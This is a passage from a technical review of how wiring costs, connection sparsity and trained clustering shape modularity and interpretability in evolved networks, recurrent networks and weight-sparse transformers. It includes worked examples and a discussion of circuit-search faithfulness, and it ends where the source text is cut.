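Modularity and hierarchy rose together, so it was hard to tell which one mattered. To separate them, Mengistu and colleagues evolved more networks with both a connection cost and a pressure for low modularity (Q). These networks were no more modular than those evolved without a connection cost, but they were more hierarchical and computed the answers to more of the intermediate questions. Low Q therefore doesn't rule out a network having parts with identifiable functions.

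Networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster to a related task than networks evolved without one. However, Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that having few connections could explain some or all of this advantage. They didn't separate the effects of hierarchy and sparsity, and all their tasks were hierarchical.

### Replications and other kinds of network

Tests of the idea before the retina experiment gave mixed results. Clune and colleagues recount that Jacobs and Jordan (1992) found more modularity when they favored short connections in a network that learned its task, but that Bullinaria (2001) did not get the same result with other learning methods. After the retina experiment, another group confirmed the main effect in the design of communication networks on computer chips. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes how giving connection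 cost more weight led to more modular designs.

Espinosa-Soto's simulations of gene networks suggest that sparsity plays a more limited role. He selected networks of ten genes first for settling into one pattern of activity, and later for settling into a second one as well. Half the genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other half had to switch. After selection for the second pattern, connections became concentrated within these two halves, and the normalized modularity of this division rose from −0.14 to 2.57. In networks with more than twice as many connections, it still rose from 0.07 to 1.29. Sparsity therefore strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary for it. The simulation is not a direct replication, because mutation rates kept the networks sparse, rather than a selection penalty on connections.

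Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, evolved *reservoir* networks to predict a chaotic system. The internal connections of these networks are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output. Over the generations, connection cost fell steeply while modularity stayed within a narrow middle range. But evolution could adjust only five general settings, such as the number of neurons and how many connections each had. It could not adjust individual connections, so it had little opportunity to produce modules for particular jobs.

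It is also unclear how far the results for small networks extend to large ones. Mengistu and colleagues' main networks had at most 58 connections, about half as many as those in the retina experiment, and both kinds were small enough to test on every possible input. Size can change whether modules are useful. Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, found that a small modular network was less efficient than one of two non-modular designs, while a large modular network was usually at least as efficient as both. Later researchers have made larger tests possible by adding connection costs to networks that learn by gradual training, as in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025).

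None of these experiments measured whether people understood the networks better. Clune and colleagues write that functional modules make evolved networks "easier to understand", but they did not ask anyone to explain a network or predict its answers. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, are more cautious, warning that when modules evolve without guidance, the way they divide the task may be hard to interpret. They tried rewarding networks for matching a division that a person had recommended. This worked well on the retina task, where the two halves are obvious, but less well when a simulated robot had to learn to walk and the best division was unclear.

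## Wiring costs in trained networks and what their modules do

Penalizing a connection just for existing suits evolution better than gradual training. For gradual training, researchers usually use an L1 penalty that multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the length of its connection, so longer connections are penalized more. Networks trained this way become more modular, and the wiring of small ones can be simple enough to read by eye. It is less clear that their modules have separate jobs.

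### Adding distance to the loss

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a method called brain-inspired modular training. They space the neurons of each layer along a line, stack the layers on top of one another and minimize

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|+y_*\sum_j|b_j|\Big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss, $d_{ij}$ is the length of the connection with weight $w_{ij}$, $b_j$ is a neuron's bias and $y_*$ is the distance between layers. If all the connections had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

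Penalizing the distance between connected neurons breaks a symmetry. If two neurons in a layer trade places and keep all their weights, the network computes the same function and has the same L1 and L2 penalties, so ordinary training doesn't favor placing related neurons next to each other. Suppose two neurons each send one connection of weight 1 to the next layer, and that neighboring neurons and neighboring layers are one unit apart. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the connections run straight or cross. Measured along grid lines, the straight connections have a total length of 2 and the crossed ones 4, so only the distance cost favors uncrossing them.

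Gradual training can get stuck before it uncrosses crossed connections, because moving a neuron's function across the layer means weakening connections that the network's predictions still depend on. Liu and colleagues therefore also swap neurons directly, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Every 200 training steps, they take the neurons with the largest total weights and swap each with the neuron in its layer that reduces the wiring cost most, if any swap reduces it.

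### Wiring simple enough to read

Liu and colleagues tried the method on small problems whose structure they mostly knew in advance:

| Task | Result without the method | Result with it | What the wiring revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no inputs in common | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 | Two separate modules |
| Three sums built from the same squares | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 | One neuron for each square |
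| Distance between two points | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 | A neuron for the squared distance |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% correct | 100% correct | Three modules |
| Combining permutations of four objects | 100% correct | 100% correct | Nine active input neurons, one of which separates even from odd permutations |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct | No connections from blank pixels at the edges |

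The losses on the formulas are small, but two of them are about 8 and 11 times higher than without the method. Because the networks were not compared at equal loss, some of the simplicity could come from a less exact solution. A comparison with plain L1 on another regression task is more informative. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules, while adding both the distance penalty and neuron swapping produced two parallel modules and a lower test loss. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain the readable layout, although Liu and colleagues judged readability by eye.

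Liu and colleagues' diagrams make the networks look somewhat sparser than they are, because the diagrams include every weight but show small ones as lines too thin to see. On a simple classification task, the researchers set each visible weight to zero in turn. Each removal caused some wrong classifications, so all the visible weights were necessary.

In the network for addition modulo 59 (addition on a clock with 59 hours), the modules are easy to see but hard to separate. Removing one of the three lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. The modules must depend on one another for most answers, so a person couldn't understand the network by studying each in isolation. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but if each voter usually had the right answer, any two could manage without the third.

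The layout also depended on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only one millionth to the starting weights considerably changed this network's final wiring. The number of modules varied with the random seed and was usually odd. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another that learned the same task.

All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop within two hours. The closest to a language model was a two-layer *transformer*, the type of network language models use, which had to infer the slope of a line from an example. Its wiring showed which neurons were active, but no single neuron determined the slope. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extended the method to reinforcement learning,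 in which a network learns from rewards, and added ways to find modules without relying on visual inspection.

### Modular wiring with mixed neurons

Recurrent networks are a closer match to the brain because their neurons can all connect to one another. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, placed the neurons of such networks in three-dimensional space and trained them on simple inference tasks. As *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) explains, their penalty scales each recurrent weight by two factors:

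$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|\,D_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is their *communicability*, which measures how easily signals can travel between them by any route. In its basic form, communicability is

$$C=e^{A}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{A^k}{k!}$$

where $A$ is the matrix of connection strengths. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^k$ adds up all the routes of $k$ steps between the two neurons, and dividing by $k!$ gives long routes little influence. Within a network, a connection of a given weight is therefore most expensive if it is long and joins two neurons that signals can already travel between easily.

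The trained networks were modular and had *small-world* wiring, which combines tight clusters with short routes between any two neurons. Neurons with similar functions lay near one another. But the neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that individual neurons responded to more than one variable, a code that Achterberg and colleagues describe as energetically efficient. The networks therefore had modular structure, which is one kind of interpretability, but not single-variable neurons, which are another.

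A small calculation shows why short wiring doesn't generally favor neurons with one variable each. Suppose two output neurons need the mixtures $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, and that two hidden neurons lie between them and the inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$. The hidden neurons are 1 unit from the inputs and 5 units from the outputs. There are two simple solutions:

| What the hidden neurons carry | Short connections | Long connections | Total of length × weight |
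|---|---|---|---|
| One variable each | 2 of size 1 | 4 of size 0.71 | 16.1 |
| One mixture each | 4 of size 0.71 | 2 of size 1 | 12.8 |

Mixing first has the lower total because fewer signals have to travel far. If the hidden neurons were close to the outputs, the two totals would be reversed. A distance penalty can therefore favor either mixed or separate neurons, depending on where signals start and end. By contrast, penalizing activity energy always favored separate neurons in the linear theory if the variables were range independent.

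*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) compared a plain L1 penalty with penalties based on distance, communicability or both. Spatial embedding led to modular wiring with low entropy (low disorder) in both ordinary recurrent networks and networks of spiking neurons. Aslan and Nitschke (2025), in *Paying the Price for Reach*, used a similar penalty on a foraging task and found that the emergence of efficient wiring depended on network size.

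### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built and trained two recurrent modules to test whether modular wiring leads to separate jobs. Each module had connections between all its own neurons and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections to the other module.

The network received two handwritten digits. It had to report one of them if both were even or both odd, and the other otherwise. To keep the task balanced, it also had to answer the reverse question. In the basic version, each module received one digit. In an ideal division of labor, each module recognizes its own digit and sends the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is even or odd.

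With two modules of equal size, Q follows directly from $p$. If each module has $n$ neurons, there are $2n^2$ connections inside the modules and $2pn^2$ between them, so the share inside is $1/(1+p)$. Random endpoints would put half of the connections inside, so

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The highest possible Q for two modules is 0.5. To get a Q of 0.4, we need $p=1/9$, so about 11% of the possible connections between the modules are still there. Béna and Goodman used 25 neurons per module in their first experiment, which allows 625 connections in each direction:

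| Connections in each direction | Fraction of those possible (p) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 |
| 208 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

A network with a Q of 0.4 has 69 connections in each direction to carry one bit, even though it looks highly modular. Most of the range that matters for isolation is in the last tenth of the scale.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, each of which compares how much a module represents its own digit with how much it represents the other one:

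- For *probing*, they froze the trained network and trained a separate small network to identify each digit from one module's activity. A specialized module should reveal its own digit and little about the other.
- For *ablation*, they trained one such readout on both modules together, then switched off a module and measured how much worse the readout became at identifying each digit.
- For *correlation*, they held one digit fixed while varying the other and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

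All three showed that specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Test accuracy increased with the number of connections between the modules, so the network benefited from using the extra ones, and its loss did not penalize their use.

These measures assess what information a module holds, which is slightly different from what the module does. A module could hold information about the second digit without using it in its answer. Even the ablation test measured how well a new readout could identify digits, rather than how well the network performed its own task. Still, someone trying to understand one module would have to check whether the extra information mattered.

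### Tight resources and separable inputs

Béna and Goodman then varied the size of the modules, the number of connections between them and the similarity of the two digits. Specialization was strongest when resources were scarce, but the resource that mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only one digit, it was the number of connections between the modules, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, it was the number of neurons, and the modules began to specialize once they were too small for either to recognize both digits alone.

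A shortage of neurons thus had a different effect here than in the toy models of superposition, where it made features share neurons. Both results can hold because a group of neurons can specialize in one digit while each neuron in the group responds to several features of that digit.

Specialization also required separable inputs. It disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because either one then gave a lot of information about the other. It was stronger when each module received letters from its own part of the alphabet, so that learning to recognize one set was less useful for recognizing the other. This dependence on correlation is similar to that in the early theory of single-variable neurons. But in the later theory of Dorrell and colleagues, strongly correlated variables could still have separate neurons as long as all the extreme combinations occurred. Béna and Goodman's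 experiment doesn't test this difference between the theories.

Modules also specialized more when their outputs first passed through a narrow layer of five neurons. With separate outputs, the more confident module determined the answer, and one module often ended up determining every answer. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialization. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that having one module determine the answer while the other helps is also a kind of specialization, which their measures don't detect.

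Specialization could also change within a fraction of a trial. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization dropped as soon as they started to communicate. It kept falling if the inputs were noisy, because each new time step brought information worth sharing. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialize in it. Ablating a module at a single time step may therefore give a result that no longer holds a few steps later.

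These networks were small, and the researchers imposed the modules from the start. The results show that a moderately high Q is not enough for specialization, but not whether modules that form under a wiring cost would specialize more.

### Modules that form during training

Some evidence suggests that they do. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, placed 131 recurrent neurons at random points on a circle and penalized each connection for its weight and length. During training, they repeatedly removed connections and added new ones, which were more likely to be short. They kept the total number of connections constant, which addresses Espinosa-Soto's point that the modularity score Q tends to rise when a network has fewer connections.

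As the penalty grew, Q rose and peaked near the penalty that gave the highest accuracy. With larger penalties, both fell. Networks with a suitable wiring cost were more accurate than those without one across several tasks and types of recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues also removed whole modules from a network that recognized human activities, such as walking and lying down. Removing some modules almost eliminated the network's ability to recognize certain activities, while other removals did not harm recognition of the activity tested and could even improve it. A network trained without the wiring cost didn't develop the same distinct modules.

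The two studies set different standards, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Béna and Goodman's. Unequal damage shows that modules contribute differently, but not that each handles one activity, since several modules could be necessary for the same one. The networks also differed. Zhang and colleagues' networks had fewer than 10% of the possible connections in the whole layer, whereas Béna and Goodman connected every neuron within a module. Zhang and colleagues also applied the wiring cost to all the recurrent connections throughout training, which favored removing long connections that contributed little to accuracy.

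The pressure to save wiring may matter more than the wiring pattern it produces. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) gave recurrent networks modular or small-world connections from the start, without a wiring budget, and found no change in performance. It argues that these patterns are efficient ways to save wiring, so a network without that pressure gains nothing from them.

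Long connections take more wiring, but they can be useful because they delay signals. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025), networks of spiking neurons learned to classify spoken digits by adjusting both their weights and their neurons' positions, with the distance between two neurons setting the delay. Even without a distance penalty, inputs for similar sound frequencies came to connect most strongly to neurons in similar places. With a distance penalty, modularity rose steadily as the penalty was strengthened, whereas with a plain L1 penalty it peaked at a weaker setting and then declined.

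Mészáros and colleagues' networks also relied more on local connections. Removing the longest connections harmed networks with learned positions less than networks that had learned each delay separately, while removing random or small weights affected both kinds about equally. But the link between neurons' positions and sound frequency shows only that neighboring neurons receive similar inputs, which is weaker evidence of separate functions than an ablation would provide.

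The test on the most realistic images, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), used 100 categories of photographs and a *vision transformer*, a transformer that classifies images. An added loss encouraged spatial locality. The researchers transferred activations between runs to measure how much of a behavior a group of neurons could produce. At one setting, spatial clusters were 2.79 times as effective as random groups of the same size, and this advantage grew with the strength of the added loss.

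Individual neurons became no more monosemantic. Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations used 11% fewer latents per input, but the share of dead latents, which never became active, rose 19-fold. It might therefore be easier to find where a behavior happens, but no easier to say what each neuron means. Achterberg and colleagues similarly found modular wiring and neurons with mixed selectivity.

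### Training for clusters directly

Penalizing long connections encourages modules indirectly. Researchers can also choose the groups in advance and penalize connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) showed that simple networks can be trained to divide more easily into clusters with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define *clusterability* as the share of squared weight that stays within the chosen clusters:

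$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

With random weights and $k$ equal clusters, $C$ is about $1/k$. In an ordinary image classifier, $C$ reached only about 0.6 even after a search for two good clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to minimize the usual loss minus $\lambda C$. They assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily, because starting from better clusters made no lasting difference. A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with almost no weight between its clusters.

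The researchers measured the size of each label's circuit by removing connections that didn't help recognize that label and counting the remaining parameters. Circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those in clustered networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 37.5% more on handwritten digits.

Part of this reduction may come from sparsity rather than from modules. Dividing a layer into four equal clusters with no connections between them removes three quarters of its possible weights before the search for a circuit begins. An equally sparse network without clusters would be a useful control, but the comparison here was with networks whose connections were not limited in this way.

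The claims about specialization have changed. An earlier paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that clusters learned separate circuits for different labels. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025, saying that some interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well. The first versions of the 2025 paper still described clusters that specialized in labels such as "truck" or "deer". In the July 2025 version, Golechha and colleagues concluded that clustered models form smaller circuits but show no more task specialization than ordinary models.

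A result in an earlier version already pointed that way. The researchers divided parts of the language model GPT-2 into four clusters and kept one cluster on at a time. For examples that the full model got right, they counted how many clusters failed alone. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the clustered model. On most examples, only one or two of the clustered model's four failed.

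At first, Golechha and colleagues took this to mean that the model needed only one or two clusters for most examples. But if only one or two of the four clusters fail on their own, at least two others each succeed on their own, which is redundancy and close to the opposite of specialization. The penalty allows this because four clusters that all do the same job can have a clusterability of 1. Researchers may therefore find a cluster easy to study in isolation but learn nothing from it about how the network divides its work.

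### Penalizing paths instead of single weights

Every penalty so far applies to single weights, even when communicability adjusts its strength. In a recurrent network, though, a signal usually passes through several connections before it affects the output. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, therefore measure and penalize whole paths. If $W$ contains all the weights between input, hidden and output neurons, they calculate

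$$R=\sum_{k}(\alpha W)^k$$

up to a maximum path length. Each entry of $W^k$ multiplies the weights along every path of $k$ steps between two neurons and adds up the products. The factor $\alpha$, which they set to 0.8, reduces the influence of longer paths. They then take the part of $R$ that links inputs to outputs, called $R_{io}$.

They first used $R_{io}$ to examine networks that had already learned a task. In one task, 16 noisy inputs formed four groups, and the network had to compute the average of each group over five time steps. The ideal solution connects each output only to inputs from its own group. $R_{io}$ correlated with this pattern at 0.99, while the weights between hidden neurons correlated with it at only 0.24. The gap was even wider when the network had to add, subtract or multiply the groups' values.

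This comparison may understate how informative the weights are. Hidden neurons have no fixed order, so shuffling them would change the weights' correlation with the ideal pattern without affecting what the network computes. Even perfectly separate hidden modules could have a low correlation. $R_{io}$ doesn't depend on that order, but it can show which inputs affect which outputs without showing which hidden neurons are involved. If every neuron simply added up its inputs, $R_{io}$ would be close to a summary of the network's overall function.

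Separating the paths by length showed when the network used its inputs, because a longer path carries information from an earlier time step. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the signal with noise at every other step, the expected group structure appeared in paths of even length, which carried the signal, but not in paths of odd length, which carried noise.

They next trained networks with a penalty on the sum of $|R_{io}|$ and compared them with networks trained with an L1 penalty on the weights. On both tasks they tried, the best path-penalized network had a lower test error than the best L1 network. It also had larger weights but a much lower total path strength. Path-penalized networks remained accurate under strong penalties that made L1 networks fail.

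A network can have larger weights but weaker paths partly because paths can cancel. Suppose an input reaches an output through two hidden neurons. Both weights on the first path are 1, and the weights on the second are 1 and −1. The products are 1 and −1, so together the paths add nothing to $R_{io}$, although the four weights have an L1 penalty of 4. The path penalty is therefore the same as if the input and output were not connected. Someone tracing the circuit would still find four strong weights, and if the hidden neurons were nonlinear, the paths might not cancel on every input.

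## Language models trained with few nonzero weights

Researchers have mostly tested penalties on connection length in small networks, using tasks they designed themselves. Gao and colleagues applied a simpler constraint to language models, limiting the number of connections regardless of their length. The trained models contained circuits small enough to draw on a whiteboard. However, a replication found that searching for small circuits can also produce ones that don't match how the model works.

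### Keeping only the largest weights

For each token, a transformer stores a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each entry in the list is a *channel*. Every layer reads from the channels and adds the result of its computation back to them. *MLP layers* consist of neurons and process one token at a time, while *attention layers* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel.

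Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code that versions of GPT-4 had written. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Training started with dense weights. Over the first half of training, the researchers steadily lowered the limit on nonzero weights, until only about the largest 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

After a weight is set to zero, training still updates it at the next step, but it stays nonzero only if that one update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. This makes it hard to swap one connection for another late in training, which may be one reason starting with dense weights helped so much.

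The researchers also limited activations, though much less severely than weights. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, they kept the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero. This improved the tradeoff between accuracy and circuit size, but stricter limits made it worse. Weight sparsity by itself also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer large values.

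One part of the model is dense by design. It is a table of scores for every pair of consecutive tokens, and the model adds these scores to its final outputs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each simply represents how likely one token is to follow another. The sparse weights therefore don't have to store this information.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

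To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. Their nodes are very fine-grained. Each is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or one layer's connection to a single residual channel for reading or writing. The search minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}+c\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ is the penalty per node. Since a switch has no positions between on and off, the search uses the slope of a smooth curve to decide which way to push it. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token.

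After the search, the researchers adjusted $k$ until the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They also rescaled and shifted the final outputs, because the reduced models' probabilities were often badly calibrated. For each combination of model and task, they ran 256 searches with different settings.

These circuits are one-sixteenth the size of those in comparable dense models, partly because size is measured by counting edges. If a circuit contains ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, a dense model has 100 edges between the two groups, while a sparse model might have ten. Having fewer edges makes the circuit easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the sparse model uses fewer channels or neurons.

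### A circuit for closing quotes

The simplest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. It depends on an attention head, a part of an attention layer that decides which earlier tokens to copy from. The current token supplies a *query* $q$, and each token $t$ up to that point supplies a *key* $k_t$ and a *value* $v_t$. These are usually lists of numbers, but this circuit needs only one number for each. The head outputs a weighted average of the values:

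$$\sum_t a_t v_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}$$

The circuit works in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which determines the prediction.

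For illustration, suppose that $qk_t$ is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 30 other tokens. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the opening quote gets 2,981/3,011, or 99%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99, and the text inside the string hardly affects the result.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To check the claim that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value on ordinary code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's contribution.

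The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used to close quotes. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same single meaning on ordinary code as on the task. With so few edges, a person might still be able to work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The researchers were less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand, even though they had chosen all three because the circuits looked simple.

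### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing brackets produced the predictions about errors on long lists and stray brackets. It begins with a signal at each opening bracket. An attention head then reads this signal with a query close to zero, which makes all the attention weights equal. Its output is therefore the average

$$\text{depth signal}\approx\frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens so far}}$$

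A second head compares this signal with a threshold. If the signal is strong enough, the model closes two brackets, and otherwise one.

Suppose the threshold is 0.075. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has a signal of 0.1, while a flat list with one has 0.05, so the model gets both right. After 27 tokens, the nested list's signal drops to 0.074, and the model closes only one bracket. A stray bracket in a comment before the flat list doubles that list's signal to 0.1, and the model closes two brackets instead of one.

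The full model's errors on long lists closely tracked the size of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. This suggests that they compute an average too, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

Gao and colleagues simplified this circuit by hand. In the full model, a later attention layer amplifies the depth signal, but they left that layer out and strengthened the signal directly. To check this simplification, they replaced the layer's contribution to the signal with a linear function of the earlier one. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. They warn that rescaling nodes like this can hide superposition if researchers do it freely.

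The simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges. But the six channels at the center of the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and other parts the description leaves out have another 1,217. On harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, but they also suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be useful to the network.

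### How size changes the tradeoff

In a model of fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues call the best available combinations of circuit size and prediction quality the capability-interpretability *frontier*. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better, because each neuron then had fewer connections and there were more ways to arrange them.

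Recording which of $N$ weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0\log_2 N$ bits, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Making the model eight times larger adds about three bits for each nonzero weight. Some of the model's complexity therefore moves into the choice of which connections exist. This suits a person reading the model fairly well, because the connections are visible.

Other measures of interpretability didn't always improve when circuits got smaller. A full explanation of a node has to include how strong its activation is, unless the node is simply on or off. Gao and colleagues tested whether nodes could be treated as on or off by replacing each activation in a circuit with one of two fixed values. This tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. Training for longer lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger.

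It is unclear how far the frontier extends. The largest sparse models had tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that keeping models interpretable beyond that size was still difficult. Korznikov and colleagues trained a story model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights, but it was also too small to test whether abstract reasoning becomes easier to read.

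### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* to translate between them. They placed a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and its decoder turns them back.

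Training adds three goals to the usual prediction loss. First, each bridge should accurately predict one model's activations from the other's. Second, the final output should match the dense model's when the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there. Third, it should also match when the sparse model goes first. Ideally, every mixture of dense and sparse layers would work, but $L$ layers allow $2^L$ mixtures, so the researchers trained only those that switch models once.

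They then used the bridges to carry an edit from the sparse model to the dense one. In the sparse model, they set a channel that represents the quote type to its value for a single quote, although the string had opened with a double quote. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, concerning whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

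These edits show that the bridge can locate information in the dense model about the type of quote, and that this information affects the model's answer. The dense model may still compute this information in different steps from the sparse one. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

### Why zeros don't save energy

A missing connection in a brain needs no material or energy, but on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for neural networks, multiplying by a zero weight normally takes as long as multiplying by any other number. The fastest parts of the chip multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and can't skip zeros scattered irregularly among them.

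Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Based on these speeds alone, skipping the zeros should save time once fewer than about 1 in 16 weights are nonzero. In practice, it saved time only below about 1 in 100, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is inefficient.

To choose which weights to keep, training also has to calculate updates for all of them, including those at zero, and store running averages of past updates. A sparse model also needs far more weights in total to match a dense model's loss. Together with the hardware problem, this helps explain why the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones. They therefore almost certainly use much more energy, despite having fewer nonzero connections.

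Better software could close part of the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models to catch up even on specialized chips. Sparse models need chips that can send any number in memory to any multiplier, and the extra wiring this requires takes up space that could hold more multipliers.

Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will train the most capable models with few nonzero weights. Their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to avoid the inefficiency of sparse training: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

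### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Finding a small circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the full model performs the task that way. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained his own sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits with a similar method. He tested three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence
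- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark

Drori confirmed the main result on the first two tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. He measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuits on the first two tasks did not just have fewer edges between the same nodes.

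He then changed the first task into nonsense by making "is" the right answer after a male name and "when" the right answer after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but there is no reason the full model would have learned the nonsense task.

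This is possible because choosing the nodes is a kind of training. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 of them. The model already distinguishes male from female names, so the search only has to find a combination that connects this signal to the wrong words. Checking whether the full model can do the task would reveal this problem, but others are harder to catch.

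In one circuit for the real pronoun task, an attention head copied the name's gender to the end of the sentence by averaging equally over all the tokens. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit did not need to attend to the name because it contained only values that were large on names and tiny elsewhere. Ablating those values in the full model would probably harm its answers too, so the circuit could pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity while leaving out the head's attention to the name, an important step.

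Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and the full model. In the circuit, one node identified questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another was negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model. Someone who labeled these nodes from their behavior in the circuit would therefore have mislabeled them.

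The last problem was that some circuits failed on new kinds of input. In the task with two people, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit can solve these by using the first person's gender, which is the correct method, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, which always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, but many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that got almost all of them wrong. The searches differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

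Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, but says his results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is promising. The comparison of circuit sizes is less reliable, though, because it depends on that search. A better search might find larger circuits in both kinds of model, which could change the ratio of their sizes.

### How normalization and ablation shape a circuit

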